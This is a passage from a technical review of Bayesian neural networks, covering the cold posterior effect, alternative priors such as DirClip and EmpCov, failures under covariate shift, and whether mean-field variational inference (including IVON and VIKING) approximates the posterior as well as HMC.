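For every prior, the experiments used the same stochastic gradient sampler, a modified version of the one from 2020, and ran five chains of 2,700 epochs per setting. The table compares the new priors with an independent Gaussian.

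| Network and data | New prior | Predictions | Cold posterior effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | Heavy-tailed | Better, clearly so at T = 1 | Gone or reversed |
| Convolutional, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | Heavy-tailed | Similar at T = 1, worse when cooled | Gone |
| Convolutional, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | Correlated | Slightly better | About the same |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Correlated | Better, mostly when cooled | Stronger |
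| Fully connected, nine regression datasets | Heavy-tailed | About the same | None under any prior |

The fully connected result is good evidence that a standard prior can cause the cold posterior effect. With the same likelihood, data and sampler, and with unaltered training images, a new family of prior made T = 1 about the best temperature, and warmer posteriors did worse.

The convolutional results fit the prior explanation less well. SGD also gave the small convolutional network heavy-tailed weights, yet heavy-tailed priors did worse there than the Gaussian. With the heavy-tailed priors, cooling harmed the predictions, so the disappearance of the cold posterior effect does not show that they were good priors. The correlated prior improved the ResNet, but it helped more at low temperatures and so strengthened the effect. These ResNet runs used data augmentation, and without it the effect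 almost disappeared, so a better prior was not needed to remove the effect.

A fixed sampler also approximates some posteriors better than others. For the ResNet without augmentation, the R-hat of the log prior density was 1.40 under the independent Gaussian and 1.20 under the correlated one. Both are well above the modern limit of 1.01, so some of the correlated prior's advantage may come from a posterior that is easier to sample. In the regression runs, R-hat was between 1.5 and 2.5, which makes their null result weak evidence.

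Fortuin and colleagues repeated the ResNet comparison with mean-field variational inference, and the choice of prior made almost no difference. Predictions were far worse than with sampling on every measure except calibration, particularly when the KL term had its full weight. They suspect that a product of independent Gaussians is too crude an approximation for the prior to have much influence. Anyone comparing priors with this method alone would wrongly conclude that the prior is unimportant, which is one reason Cheng and colleagues later varied both priors and inference methods.

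### The width of the prior

The scale of the prior is its easiest property to change, and changing it has made the least difference. Fortuin and colleagues multiplied and divided the prior variance by four, and neither the ranking of the priors nor the pattern of the cold posterior effect changed. Earlier results with HMC had also been insensitive to the scale, except when the prior was very narrow.

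Marek, Paige and Izmailov (2024), in *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?*, studied how the width of a Gaussian prior affects a network's confidence, meaning the largest probability it gives to any class. They drew ResNet-20 weights from priors of different widths and computed predictions for the CIFAR-10 training images. Before training, the prior's width alone determines the confidence. Narrow priors produce networks that give each of the ten classes about 10%, and wide priors produce networks that are nearly certain of one class.

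After training, the width of the prior no longer predicted confidence. At T = 1 every posterior had low confidence, so widening the Gaussian can't produce confident predictions at that temperature. With cooling, a prior whose networks were 10% confident could lead to a posterior whose networks were 99% confident. These networks were trained with data augmentation, which already gives the labels too little weight, so the result doesn't show that prior width is irrelevant when the likelihood is sound.

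### A prior that rewards confident predictions

Since the width doesn't control confidence, Marek and colleagues put a prior on the predictions themselves. The usual choice for class probabilities ŷ₁, …, ŷ_K is the Dirichlet distribution, whose log density is, up to a constant,

Σₖ (α − 1) log ŷₖ

The Dirichlet density over class probabilities is flat at α = 1, and below 1 it favours predictions in which some classes have probabilities near zero. The prior applies this density to the network's prediction for every training image. It is a legitimate prior because it uses the images but not their labels.

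Kapoor and colleagues had tried this in 2022, but training diverged. Marek and colleagues explain why. When α is below 1, the density grows without limit as the probability of any class approaches zero, and changing a single bias in the network's last layer can bring that probability ever closer to zero. As a result, neither the density over weights nor the posterior built from it has a finite integral.

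In 2022, Kapoor and colleagues avoided the problem by approximating the prior and likelihood together with a Gaussian, which matched a cold posterior. But Marek and colleagues found that this approximation also replaces the standard likelihood with a quadratic one. Neither the implied prior nor the implied likelihood matched the cold posterior alone, so the new prior does not explain the 2022 result on its own.

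The paper's solution, DirClip, replaces log ŷₖ with max(log ŷₖ, v), where v is a floor such as −10 or −50. This bounds the density, and combining it with a Gaussian on the weights gives a valid prior. In a test with a ResNet-20 on augmented CIFAR-10, with T = 1 and the standard likelihood, lowering α from 1 raised training accuracy from 88% to 99% and test accuracy from 89% to almost 94%, which is nearly as good as a cold posterior.

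From random starting weights, this worked only for α above 0.8. Below that, accuracy fell to 10%, which is chance. The threshold follows from the gradient. When a ten-class network gives almost all its probability to a wrong class, the slope of the log density is α for the raw output of the true class and 8 − 9α for that of the wrong class. The true class gains on the wrong one only if α > 8 − 9α, or α > 0.8. Otherwise the network gives the wrong class even more probability. Marek and colleagues avoided this problem by starting the sampler from a network that already classified every training image correctly.

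DirClip also rewards tiny probabilities rather than confidence. With three classes and α = 0.01, a prediction of 99%, 0.5% and 0.5% has a density of about 3.6. A prediction that splits almost all the probability evenly between two classes and leaves 0.00002% for the third has a density of about 1,102. On test images, the networks sampled with DirClip gave almost 10% of the true labels a log-probability below −10, or less than one chance in 22,000. No network from the cold posterior made such a mistake. Test likelihood got worse as accuracy improved, and DirClip needed about 200 networks to match the likelihood that the cold posterior reached with about 20.

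Marek and colleagues also wrote down a prior that rewards confidence directly:

p(ŷ) ∝ (maxₖ ŷₖ)^(1/T − 1)

When the network's top class is correct, multiplying this prior by the ordinary likelihood gives exactly the cold likelihood. When the top class is wrong, the prior can trap a sampler in the mistake. Take two classes and T = 0.1. If the true label has probability 0.9, the product of prior and likelihood is 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35. The product falls to 0.001 when that probability is 0.5, but rises to 0.039 when it is 0.1. For each image that it starts out confidently misclassifying, a sampler has to cross a region about forty times less probable to correct the mistake. In practice, gradient methods cannot sample this posterior.

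These experiments show that cooling isn't necessary for good accuracy on CIFAR-10, since a valid prior with the standard likelihood does almost as well, but they don't show that the Gaussian prior caused the poor results. The confidence-inducing prior has one factor for every training image, so its influence grows with the dataset just as the likelihood's does. It can therefore compensate for labels under-counted because of augmentation, whichever part of the model was at fault. Marek and colleagues accept that cold posteriors are much easier to sample and remain the practical choice.

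### Weights that the training data never constrain

The evidence against the standard prior is stronger for test images that differ from the training images. HMC had predicted well on ordinary CIFAR-10 images but badly on corrupted ones. On the most heavily pixelated images, it was 44% accurate, compared with 69% for a single network trained with SGD. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues traced this failure to the prior in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021). Covariate shift means that the inputs change between training and testing while the relation between inputs and labels stays the same.

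Their simplest example is a pixel that never varies. In MNIST, pixels near the edge of the image are black, with value 0, in every training example. Let x be the value of such a pixel and w the weight that connects it to a hidden unit. The unit receives w·x plus the contributions of all the other pixels. Since x is always 0 in training, w has no effect on any prediction, and the likelihood is the same for every value of w. If the prior treats w as independent of the other weights, Bayes' rule leaves it unchanged:

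p(w | D) = p(w)

Suppose that corruption raises 100 of these pixels to a value of 1 in a test image. Izmailov and colleagues used a prior variance of 1/100 for MNIST, so in each sampled network the 100 independent weights on these pixels add noise with a variance of 100 × 1/100 = 1 to the input of every hidden unit. This noise has a standard deviation of 1 and is unrelated to the digit. In a network trained with weight decay, the same 100 weights have shrunk to zero, so the pixels have no effect.

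Averaging over many sampled networks doesn't cancel the random pushes, because the network is nonlinear. For example, a ReLU unit outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. If its clean input is 0, it outputs 0, but with the random pushes its output averages 0.40 across the sampled networks. In a model that is linear in its weights, the pushes would average to zero, and the exact Bayesian prediction would match the prediction at the posterior's peak.

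The same thing happens whenever training inputs obey an exact linear relation. If two neighbouring pixels always have equal values, the data constrain the sum of their weights but not the difference, so the difference keeps its full prior spread. Noise that makes the two pixels unequal then lets this difference affect the predictions. This explains why HMC degrades most under added noise and much less when the image is shifted or rotated. For convolutional layers, only relations within the small patches that a filter covers matter.

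The table gives the accuracy of a fully connected network on MNIST digits under several corruptions.

| Test images | Single network, weight decay | Mean-field inference | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Changed brightness | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |
| Added stripe | 34.1% | 47.7% | 34.8% |
| Changed scale | 77.6% | 70.5% | 69.5% |

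Mean-field inference beat HMC on every corrupted set here, probably because it is less accurate. It gives each weight a separate Gaussian, so it can't represent a posterior in which the difference of two weights varies freely while their sum stays fixed. It has to narrow the distributions of both weights, which removes most of the harmful spread. For the weights on a pixel that is always black, it can reproduce the prior exactly, and there it has the same weakness as HMC. Deep ensembles avoid the problem because each member is a network trained with weight decay. Here the more accurate inference gives worse predictions, so the prior is the problem.

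Izmailov and colleagues tried to repair the prior by separately changing its scale, family and structure. On MNIST, a Gaussian prior did worse than weight decay on nearly every corruption, whatever its width. Student-t priors matched or beat weight decay when the images were shifted, rotated or rescaled, but did poorly under noise, fog and changes in brightness. No family closed the gap with weight decay. Cooling the posterior to T = 0.01 helped with noise but made little difference on average.

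Changing the structure worked much better. Their prior, EmpCov, makes the first layer's weights narrow in the directions in which the training inputs don't vary. With the inputs centred on zero, let Σ be their covariance matrix:

Σ = (1/(n − 1)) Σᵢ xᵢ xᵢᵀ

The weights coming into each first-layer unit have the prior

N(0, αΣ + εI)

where α sets the scale and ε is a small positive number. If the inputs have variance s² along one of their principal directions, the weights have prior variance αs² + ε along it. For the pixel that is always black, this is just ε. With an ε of 0.0001, say, the random push from the 100 lit pixels would have a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1. EmpCov uses the training inputs but not the labels, so it is still a prior in the Bayesian sense.

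With EmpCov, HMC improved consistently on corrupted images, both for the fully connected network on MNIST and for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, and became competitive with a deep ensemble of ten networks. The gains were largest for noise and for images from a different source, such as house-number digits given to a network trained on handwritten digits.

EmpCov doesn't solve the whole problem. HMC with EmpCov still performed worse than weight decay when the contrast of CIFAR-10 images changed. The convolutional network on MNIST gained little until Izmailov and colleagues added another prior on the sum of each filter's weights. In another test, ten pixels revealed the label in the training images but not in the test images. EmpCov reduced the fully connected network's accuracy on this test from 90.8% to 87.0%, because those pixels varied a lot in training and EmpCov therefore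 gave their weights a wide prior.

The same mechanism may explain some failures even when the inputs don't shift, because a tiny dataset leaves many directions constant by chance. With 50 MNIST digits, HMC reached 53.4% accuracy and weight decay 66.4%, while with 1,000 digits both reached about 90%. Poor results on a small dataset don't by themselves show whether the prior or the approximate inference is at fault, but this mechanism is a specific way the prior could cause them.

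### The case for the plain Gaussian

Julius Kobialka, Emanuel Sommer and colleagues start from the same fact, that unconstrained weights keep their prior distribution, and end up recommending the independent Gaussian. In *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, they work it out on a linear network with one input, M hidden units and one output:

f(x) = (w₁,₁w₂,₁ + w₁,₂w₂,₂ + … + w₁,ₘw₂,ₘ) x

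The last unit has index m = M. The network can only represent straight lines through the origin. The data determine a single number, the slope β, while the network has 2M weights.

With one hidden unit, any pair of weights whose product is β gives the same function. If β is 1, the pairs (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) fit equally well, but their sums of squares are 2 and 100.01, so a Gaussian prior gives the first pair a much higher density. Kobialka and colleagues call this tendency towards equal-sized weights into and out of a unit balancedness. For deeper ReLU networks, they prove that if two adjacent layers have the same number of weights and the same prior variance, their expected sums of squared weights under the posterior are equal.

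A network with more units than the task needs can also split one unit's work among several, which Kobialka and colleagues call weight reallocation. For example, two units with weights (0.8, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.6) can replace a single unit with input and output weights (1, 1). The products of the weights, 0.64 and 0.36, still add up to 1, which leaves the function unchanged, and the squared weights still add up to 2, which leaves the prior density unchanged. The posterior therefore has a continuous ridge of equally probable settings instead of a few isolated peaks.

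Prior conformity increases with M, even when the data fix the slope β exactly. The M products, one for each unit's pair of weights, sum to β and the prior treats them all alike, so each averages β/M. Flipping both signs in a unit changes nothing, so every weight averages zero and the covariance between a unit's two weights is also β/M. For β = 1, this covariance falls from 0.5 with two units to 0.01 with a hundred. The variance of each weight approaches the prior variance, because one constraint spread over 2M weights hardly restricts any of them. A plot of any single weight then looks like the prior.

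One argument for the independent Gaussian prior is that it works well with the redundancy in network weights. It gives equal density to equivalent networks that differ only by swapped hidden units or flipped signs. It also stops the posterior from stretching out along weight pairs such as (10, 0.1), and it fills the redundant directions with a smooth distribution that joins separate peaks. Extra width makes a sampler less likely to get stuck where every ReLU unit is off and the gradient vanishes. For a single positive input to a one-layer network with M hidden units, the probability that every unit is off is 2^(−M), which is one in four for two units and about one in a million for twenty.

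Their experiments check the predicted shape of the posterior using up to 10,000 chains of 1,000 samples on small tabular datasets. In networks with four hidden layers, weights in the middle layers closely resembled the prior, while those in the first and last layers often did not. The log score mostly levelled off after 10 to 20 chains, which they take as a sign that sampling a useful approximation of the posterior is feasible.

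The benchmarks compare inference methods using the same prior. In predicting the strength of concrete, sampling had a log score of 0.04, compared with −0.51 for a deep ensemble of ten, −1.00 for mean-field inference and −1.13 for the Laplace approximation. On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet of 76,000 weights, sampling classified 82.7% of images correctly and the ensemble 82.2%. These results are good evidence that the standard prior is compatible with good predictions, but they can't show that it is better than a heavy-tailed or correlated prior, because the benchmarks test no other prior. The test sets also come from the same source as the training data, so the failure that Izmailov and colleagues found would not appear.

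The two groups' results are compatible because unconstrained directions differ in how they affect predictions on new inputs. Splitting a unit into 0.8 and 0.6 copies leaves the network's output unchanged for every possible x, so moving the weights along that direction is harmless. Changing the weight on a pixel that is always black in the training data can change the output when that pixel is not black in a new input. Kobialka and colleagues' argument for deep networks covers both kinds of direction, since it applies to every direction that leaves the training predictions unchanged to first order.

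Rügamer (2026) shows in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* that when a ReLU network has one hidden layer and more units than it needs, its weights stay uncertain even with unlimited data, but the variance of its predictions falls to zero. The analysis assumes that the inputs can vary in every direction, which is not true if a pixel is black in every image.

Symmetry is no reason to prefer the plain Gaussian to EmpCov either. EmpCov is also a Gaussian centred on zero, and it gives every hidden unit in the first layer the same distribution, so swapping units or flipping their signs leaves it unchanged. It differs from the plain Gaussian only in how it treats the inputs, and the symmetries of the hidden units don't constrain that.

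## Depth and the mean-field approximation

Mean-field variational inference fits a separate Gaussian to each weight and ignores every correlation between weights. David MacKay rejected this kind of approximation in 1992 because the weights of his small networks were strongly correlated under the posterior. If the same holds for modern networks, the approximation could make a Bayesian neural network's predictions poor even when its prior is good. Two groups later studied whether adding layers fixes the problem and reached nearly opposite conclusions, although their theorems are compatible.

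### One hidden layer

In *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) asked whether any set of independent Gaussians gives predictions like those of the exact posterior, and whether the fitting method finds such a set. They started with training data in two separate clusters. A good model should be fairly sure of its predictions at the clusters and less sure in the gap between them. They call the greater uncertainty in the gap "in-between uncertainty".

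Their first theorem concerns a fully connected network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and an independent Gaussian on every weight and bias. Take two inputs p and q, and a point r on the straight line between them. Then

Var[f(r)] ≤ Var[f(p)] + Var[f(q)]

if either of these conditions holds:

- The line passes through the origin, and r is closer to the origin than p and q are.
- The line crosses the plane where one input coordinate is zero, at a right angle, and r is closer to that plane than p and q are.

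If the prediction has a standard deviation of 0.1 at both clusters, its standard deviation cannot exceed √0.02, or about 0.14, on the stretch between them that the theorem covers. The theorem holds for any prior or optimiser, so changing either can't remove this limit.

The proof is easiest to follow with a single input x. The network computes

f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ ψ(aᵢ(x)) + b, with aᵢ(x) = uᵢx + vᵢ and ψ(a) = max(0, a)

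and because the weights are independent, the variance splits into

Var[f(x)] = Σᵢ Var[wᵢ] E[ψ(aᵢ(x))²] + Var[b] + Σᵢ E[wᵢ]² Var[ψ(aᵢ(x))]

The first sum is convex in x, so between two points it never exceeds the larger of its values at those points. In the last sum, the term for a unit with a positive average slope increases to the right of the origin and, for x > 0, is never larger at −x than at x. Its value at r therefore can't exceed its value at the right-hand end. Likewise, the term for a unit with a negative average slope can't be larger at r than at the left-hand end. No term is negative, so adding these bounds gives the theorem.

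Correlations between weights remove the restriction. Suppose f(x) = b + w₁ψ(x) + w₂ψ(−x), where b, w₁ and w₂ each have mean 0 and variance 1. If they are independent, the variance of f is 1 + x², which is lowest at the origin. If instead w₁ = w₂ = −b, then f(x) = b(1 − |x|), which has variance 1 at the origin and 0 at x = ±1. Each weight has the same distribution in both cases, but only the correlated version has lower variance at the data than in the gap.

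Foong and colleagues fitted networks with 50 hidden units to two clusters of points in a plane. HMC and the Gaussian process that corresponds to an infinitely wide network gave almost identical predictions, which were much more uncertain in the gap between the clusters than at the clusters themselves. Mean-field predictions were as confident in the gap as at the data. Since the prior and likelihood were the same and the near-exact methods did not show this problem, the approximation clearly caused the overconfidence here.

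### Two hidden layers

With two hidden layers the restriction disappears, at least in principle. Foong and colleagues prove that for any continuous mean function g and any continuous, non-negative variance function h on a closed and bounded region, some network with independent Gaussian weights matches both as closely as one likes. The construction makes the weights in the first two layers almost fixed, so that one unit in the second hidden layer computes g(x), up to a constant, and another computes √h(x). The output weight on the first unit is almost exactly 1. The weight w on the second has mean 0 and variance 1, which gives

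f(x) ≈ g(x) + w √h(x)

Nearly all the uncertainty in this network comes from a single random number, w. Each draw of w moves the whole function up or down, whereas functions drawn from an exact posterior could go up in one gap and down in another. The theorem covers only the mean and variance at each input, not how the outputs at different inputs vary together.

It also doesn't show that maximising the ELBO will find such a solution, and there are reasons to doubt that it will. The ELBO's data term depends only on predictions at the training points, so it doesn't reward uncertainty in the gap. The KL term penalises every weight that the construction holds nearly fixed. Under an N(0, 1) prior, narrowing one weight to a standard deviation of 0.01 adds about 4.1 nats to the KL term, and narrowing a thousand adds about 4,100.

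Foong and colleagues tested networks with one to ten hidden layers of 50 units on the two-cluster data. At 300 points along the line joining the clusters, they compared the standard deviation of the mean-field prediction with that of the exact prediction from an infinitely wide network, which is a Gaussian process. In the gap between the clusters, the exact standard deviation was often around ten times larger. At the clusters, mean-field inference was somewhat underconfident. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) later proved this tendency for linear regression. Adding layers did not help. With a narrower prior, the approximation was less overconfident in the gap and more underconfident at the data. HMC agreed with the Gaussian process for one and two hidden layers, but Foong and colleagues could not ensure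 that it converged for deeper networks, so those results depend on the Gaussian process alone.

A further experiment tested whether the optimiser was failing to find a good solution. Networks with two hidden layers were first fitted directly to a reference mean and variance that had in-between uncertainty. The training objective was then changed gradually to the ELBO, and training continued for 100,000 more iterations on the ELBO alone. The uncertainty in the gap disappeared, even though the data came from the model's own limiting prior and the noise level was correct. The objective therefore seems at least partly responsible, and better optimisation would not restore the uncertainty.

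Another experiment tested active learning, in which a model chooses which examples to have labelled. The dataset had 11,934 records about ship propulsion, each with 14 inputs. Each model started with five randomly chosen labelled examples, then chose 50 more, one at a time, picking the one whose label it was least sure about. The table compares the resulting error on held-out data with the error when the extra examples were chosen at random. Predicting zero for every example gives an error of about 1.

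| Hidden layers | Gaussian process, chosen labels | Gaussian process, random labels | Mean-field, chosen labels | Mean-field, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

The records form clusters that lie mostly along one direction, with many clusters between others. With one hidden layer, mean-field inference chose no records from the clusters closest to the origin and too many from the outer ones. Adding layers made its choices less harmful, but the gap between the last two columns also closed because the error with randomly chosen records doubled.

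### Correlations from multiplying matrices

In the other paper, Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020), in *Liberty or Depth*, argue that depth makes independent weights good enough. Predictions depend on weights from several layers multiplied together, and the products can be correlated when the weights are not. They put forward two hypotheses:

- **Weight Distribution Hypothesis.** Take any Bayesian neural network with a full-covariance distribution over its weights. There exists a deeper network with a mean-field distribution over its weights that induces a "similar" posterior predictive distribution over functions.
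- **True Posterior Hypothesis.** Take any sufficiently deep and wide Bayesian neural network and any posterior predictive. There exists a mean-field distribution over that network's weights that induces the same distribution over function values, with arbitrarily small error.

The mechanism is easiest to see in a network without nonlinear units, which just multiplies its input by a product of weight matrices. Let A and B be two-by-two matrices whose eight entries are independent Gaussians with mean 1 and variance 1, and let M = BA. Three of its entries are

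m₁₁ = b₁₁a₁₁ + b₁₂a₂₁

m₁₂ = b₁₁a₁₂ + b₁₂a₂₂

m₂₂ = b₂₁a₁₂ + b₂₂a₂₂

m₁₁ and m₁₂ tend to rise and fall together because they share b₁₁ and b₁₂. Each shared entry adds its variance times the means of the two entries it multiplies, which is 1, so the covariance is 2. m₁₁ and m₁₂ each have a variance of 6, because each is the sum of two products, and the product of two independent Gaussians with mean 1 and variance 1 has a variance of 3. The correlation is therefore 2/6, or about 0.33. m₁₁ and m₂₂ have no entry in common, so they are uncorrelated.

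A third matrix C of the same kind links them. The corner entries of CBA are

n₁₁ = Σᵢⱼ c₁ᵢ bᵢⱼ aⱼ₁

n₂₂ = Σᵢⱼ c₂ᵢ bᵢⱼ aⱼ₂

and every entry of B now appears in both. The covariance is 4, one for each entry of B, and the variance of each corner is 36.

| Correlation between two entries | One matrix | Product of two | Product of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same row or same column | 0 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
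| Different row and different column | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |

The correlations depend on the means and would all be zero if every mean were zero, as under the usual prior, so training has to create them by moving the means away from zero.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that the product of three or more matrices with independent weights can have correlations between every pair of entries. They also show that three matrices can reproduce the matrix-variate Gaussian, a popular structured approximation with one covariance matrix for the rows of a weight matrix and another for its columns. In their construction, the outer two matrices are fixed and the entries of the middle one have independent Gaussian distributions. But three matrices can't reproduce every possible covariance, because they have too few parameters. For layers of 16 units, three mean-field matrices have 1,536 parameters, while a full-covariance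 Gaussian over one matrix has 33,152.

A network of ReLU-type units is nonlinear overall but exactly linear in a small region around almost any input. Farquhar and colleagues extend the result to these regions for units whose output is not flat at zero. They believe it also holds for ordinary ReLU units but cannot rule out exceptions. The extension has little bearing on in-between uncertainty, which involves inputs that are far apart and activate different units.

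Farquhar and colleagues prove the True Posterior Hypothesis for regression networks with two hidden layers, provided the second is wide enough. They show that a mean-field weight distribution can match the true posterior's whole predictive density at each input, whereas Foong and colleagues had matched only its mean and variance. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that such solutions may need very wide networks and very narrow weight distributions, both of which can lower the ELBO, so variational inference may not find them.

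### Testing depth against HMC samples

Farquhar and colleagues then sampled from the posterior itself, using the No-U-Turn Sampler on networks with one to ten hidden layers and about 1,000 weights each. The networks' task was to separate two interlocking crescents of points. They fitted a Gaussian with all its correlations to the main mode of the samples, and then the best Gaussian without correlations. Dropping the correlations made the fit much worse with one hidden layer, but the difference shrank rapidly with depth by both distance measures.

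The results from the deepest ReLU networks are unreliable. The samples' accuracy was between 99.1% and 99.7% with one to four hidden layers, but fell to 95.4% with six and 74.6% with ten. Networks with leaky ReLU units that halve negative inputs stayed above 98% at every depth.

The test has three weaknesses even in shallower networks. Every chain started from a solution found by mean-field inference, which favours modes where the correlations are weak. Each run used 1,000 samples to estimate a full covariance, which has about 500,000 distinct entries for 1,000 weights. Finally, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, the comparison measures only how much worse a Gaussian fits without correlations, not how well any Gaussian fits.

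The third weakness can hide a large error. One example is the linear network that Kobialka and colleagues analysed, with 100 hidden units, a prior variance of 1 and data that fix the slope at exactly 1. The covariance between the two weights in each pair is only 0.01, so a fitted Gaussian would be almost uncorrelated, and dropping its correlations would change it very little. But the slope is the sum of the products of all 100 pairs, and drawing the weights independently would give slopes with a standard deviation of about 10.

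Farquhar (2022), in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, returned to the question using the HMC samples that Izmailov and colleagues published. Those chains started from random weights, so the first weakness does not apply. Weights within each layer were mostly uncorrelated in the text classifier and in the early layers of the ResNet-20, but the ResNet-20's middle and later layers had more correlations. Farquhar could examine only layers of up to 1,000 weights, with 150 to 400 samples per chain, and warns that some of the correlations may be estimation errors. He concludes that good mean-field approximations exist, but that nobody has shown that variational inference finds them.

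### Does dropping correlations hurt predictions?

If assuming independent weights were a severe restriction, methods that model correlations between weights should predict better. On Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, Farquhar and colleagues found that a full-covariance Gaussian beat the mean-field one in a network with a single hidden layer of four units, but not in deeper networks. They report the ten best of 100 training runs, because many runs failed. For ImageNet, they collected results from earlier papers.

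| Network | Method | Correlations | Accuracy | Negative log-likelihood | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | VOGN | none | 67.4% | 1.37 | 0.029 |
| ResNet-18 | Noisy K-FAC | matrix-variate | 66.4% | 1.44 | 0.080 |
| DenseNet-161 | SWAG | none | 78.6% | 0.86 | 0.046 |
| DenseNet-161 | SWAG | low-rank | 78.6% | 0.83 | 0.020 |
| ResNet-152 | SWAG | none | 80.0% | 0.86 | 0.057 |
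| ResNet-152 | SWAG | low-rank | 79.1% | 0.82 | 0.028 |

VOGN and Noisy K-FAC are variational methods, and SWAG fits a Gaussian to the weights that SGD passes through late in training. The accuracies are close, which supports Farquhar and colleagues. They also describe the differences in calibration as marginal, but in both SWAG comparisons the version with correlations has less than half the calibration error of the version without them.

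Similar benchmark scores also don't show that two methods are equally close to the posterior. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference*, compared ten methods with HMC on small problems. On a cubic curve with no training data in the middle, probabilistic backpropagation, which also uses independent Gaussians, scored better than HMC, with an average log score of −0.25 against −0.42. Its uncertainty in the gap was far too small, but its average prediction happened to be right there.

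On a second curve, where the exact posterior was well calibrated, HMC scored −1.40, the matrix-variate Gaussian −26.69 and mean-field inference −41.12. Yao and colleagues concluded that methods designed to capture correlations did not reliably come closer to the true posterior. The regression networks had one hidden layer, so these results do not test the claim about depth, but they show that replacing the mean-field family is not enough to fix the inference.

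Farquhar and colleagues raise fair objections to applying the one-layer theorem to large classifiers. The theorem covers only certain lines through the input space, and its bound weakens quickly as the number of inputs grows. With ten inputs, the bound allows the variance in the middle to be up to 1,024 times the average at the surrounding corners. The theorem also bounds the variance of a classifier's raw outputs, not of its decisions. They note that the largest experiment by Foong and colleagues that they examined used 55 training points with 16 inputs.

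Their own demonstration of in-between uncertainty is weaker than it looks. A mean-field network with three hidden layers was visibly more uncertain in the gap between two clusters, though less so than HMC. But they picked a temperature of 65 from a range of 0.1 to 100 to balance the prior and the data, so this is not a test of the ordinary ELBO. Foong and colleagues used no tempering. Their results are the better evidence on small regression problems, where a reference posterior is available, and show that depth does not fix the problems with mean-field inference. For large classifiers, no one has made the same comparison.

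### Mean-field training at scale

Early variational methods often trained large networks badly, which made it hard to tell whether the independent Gaussians or the optimiser was to blame. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, removed much of the optimisation problem with a method called IVON. It keeps a mean m and a standard deviation σ for each weight. At each step it draws weights θ from these Gaussians, computes the gradient g of the average loss on a small batch, and estimates the curvature for each weight as

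ĥ = g (θ − m) / σ²

For a single weight with loss ½kθ², the gradient is kθ, and ĥ averages exactly k. IVON keeps a running average h of these estimates. It uses h to scale its steps, and sets

σ = 1 / √(N(h + δ))

where N is the number of training examples and δ is the weight decay. Weights that the data constrain tightly therefore get narrow Gaussians. The curvature estimate needs only one extra multiplication per weight, so the method takes about as much computation as Adam, the standard optimiser for large networks. The weight decay also sets the prior, whose variance is 1/(Nδ). With 50,000 examples and a weight decay of 0.0001, this would be 0.2, a good deal narrower than the N(0, 1) prior of the 2020 experiments.

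Shen and colleagues trained GPT-2 language models from scratch on about 50 billion tokens. The largest had 773 million weights and reached a perplexity (lower is better) of 12.6, compared with 13.0 with AdamW, a variant of Adam. The table gives their results for image classifiers. "Mean only" uses m as the weights of a single network, and "64 samples" averages the predictions of 64 networks drawn from the fitted Gaussians.

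| Network and data | Training | Accuracy | Negative log-likelihood | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | SGD | 76.6% | 0.917 | 0.038 |
| | IVON, mean only | 77.3% | 0.884 | 0.035 |
| | IVON, 64 samples | 77.5% | 0.869 | 0.022 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | SGD | 74.5% | 1.083 | 0.113 |
| | IVON, mean only | 74.5% | 1.284 | 0.152 |
| | IVON, 64 samples | 75.1% | 0.912 | 0.021 |

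On ImageNet, most of the gain in accuracy comes from training with noisy weights, since the mean weights alone give most of that gain. On CIFAR-100, averaging predictions over sampled weights matters much more. The mean weights alone are worse calibrated than the SGD network, and the average of 64 samples is far better calibrated than both.

These results show that mean-field training can work in large networks. Researchers still use the method, as in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026), which studies how models learn from examples in their input. But good scores don't establish that IVON's Gaussians resemble the posterior. Shen and colleagues compared IVON mainly with single networks and with approximations that need little compute, such as SWAG. Mean-field methods have usually performed worse than ensembles and samplers in comparisons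 that hold the prior fixed.

### Putting the correlations back

Fadel, Roy and colleagues (2025) report in *VIKING* that IVON tends to learn nearly the same variance for every weight, and show this when training on CIFAR-10. They take this as a sign that the fitted posterior is inaccurate. One possible cause, based on the formula for σ, is that the curvature estimates are small next to δ, so every weight keeps the width of the prior.

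They trace the trouble with mean-field inference to redundancy in the weights. Rescaling the weights into and out of a unit can leave the function unchanged, and independent Gaussians can't follow the curved ridges that this creates in the posterior. Their method, VIKING, divides the directions in weight space into two groups. Moving a small distance along the first group, the kernel, leaves the loss on every training example unchanged. The remaining directions, the image, change the fit. The approximate posterior is a Gaussian around the current weights with covariance

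Σ = σ_ker² P + σ_im² (I − P)

where P is the matrix that projects onto the kernel. This has only two variances for the whole network, yet it correlates all the weights with one another, because the kernel directions generally combine many weights.

To draw a sample, VIKING generates a random vector with one entry per weight, splits it into its kernel and image parts, multiplies each part by its own standard deviation and adds the result to the current weights. Splitting the vector takes the most computation, because P has as many rows and columns as the network has weights. VIKING avoids building P by solving a system of equations with one unknown per training example, working through the data in small batches. Training then adjusts the centre and the two standard deviations to maximise the ordinary ELBO.

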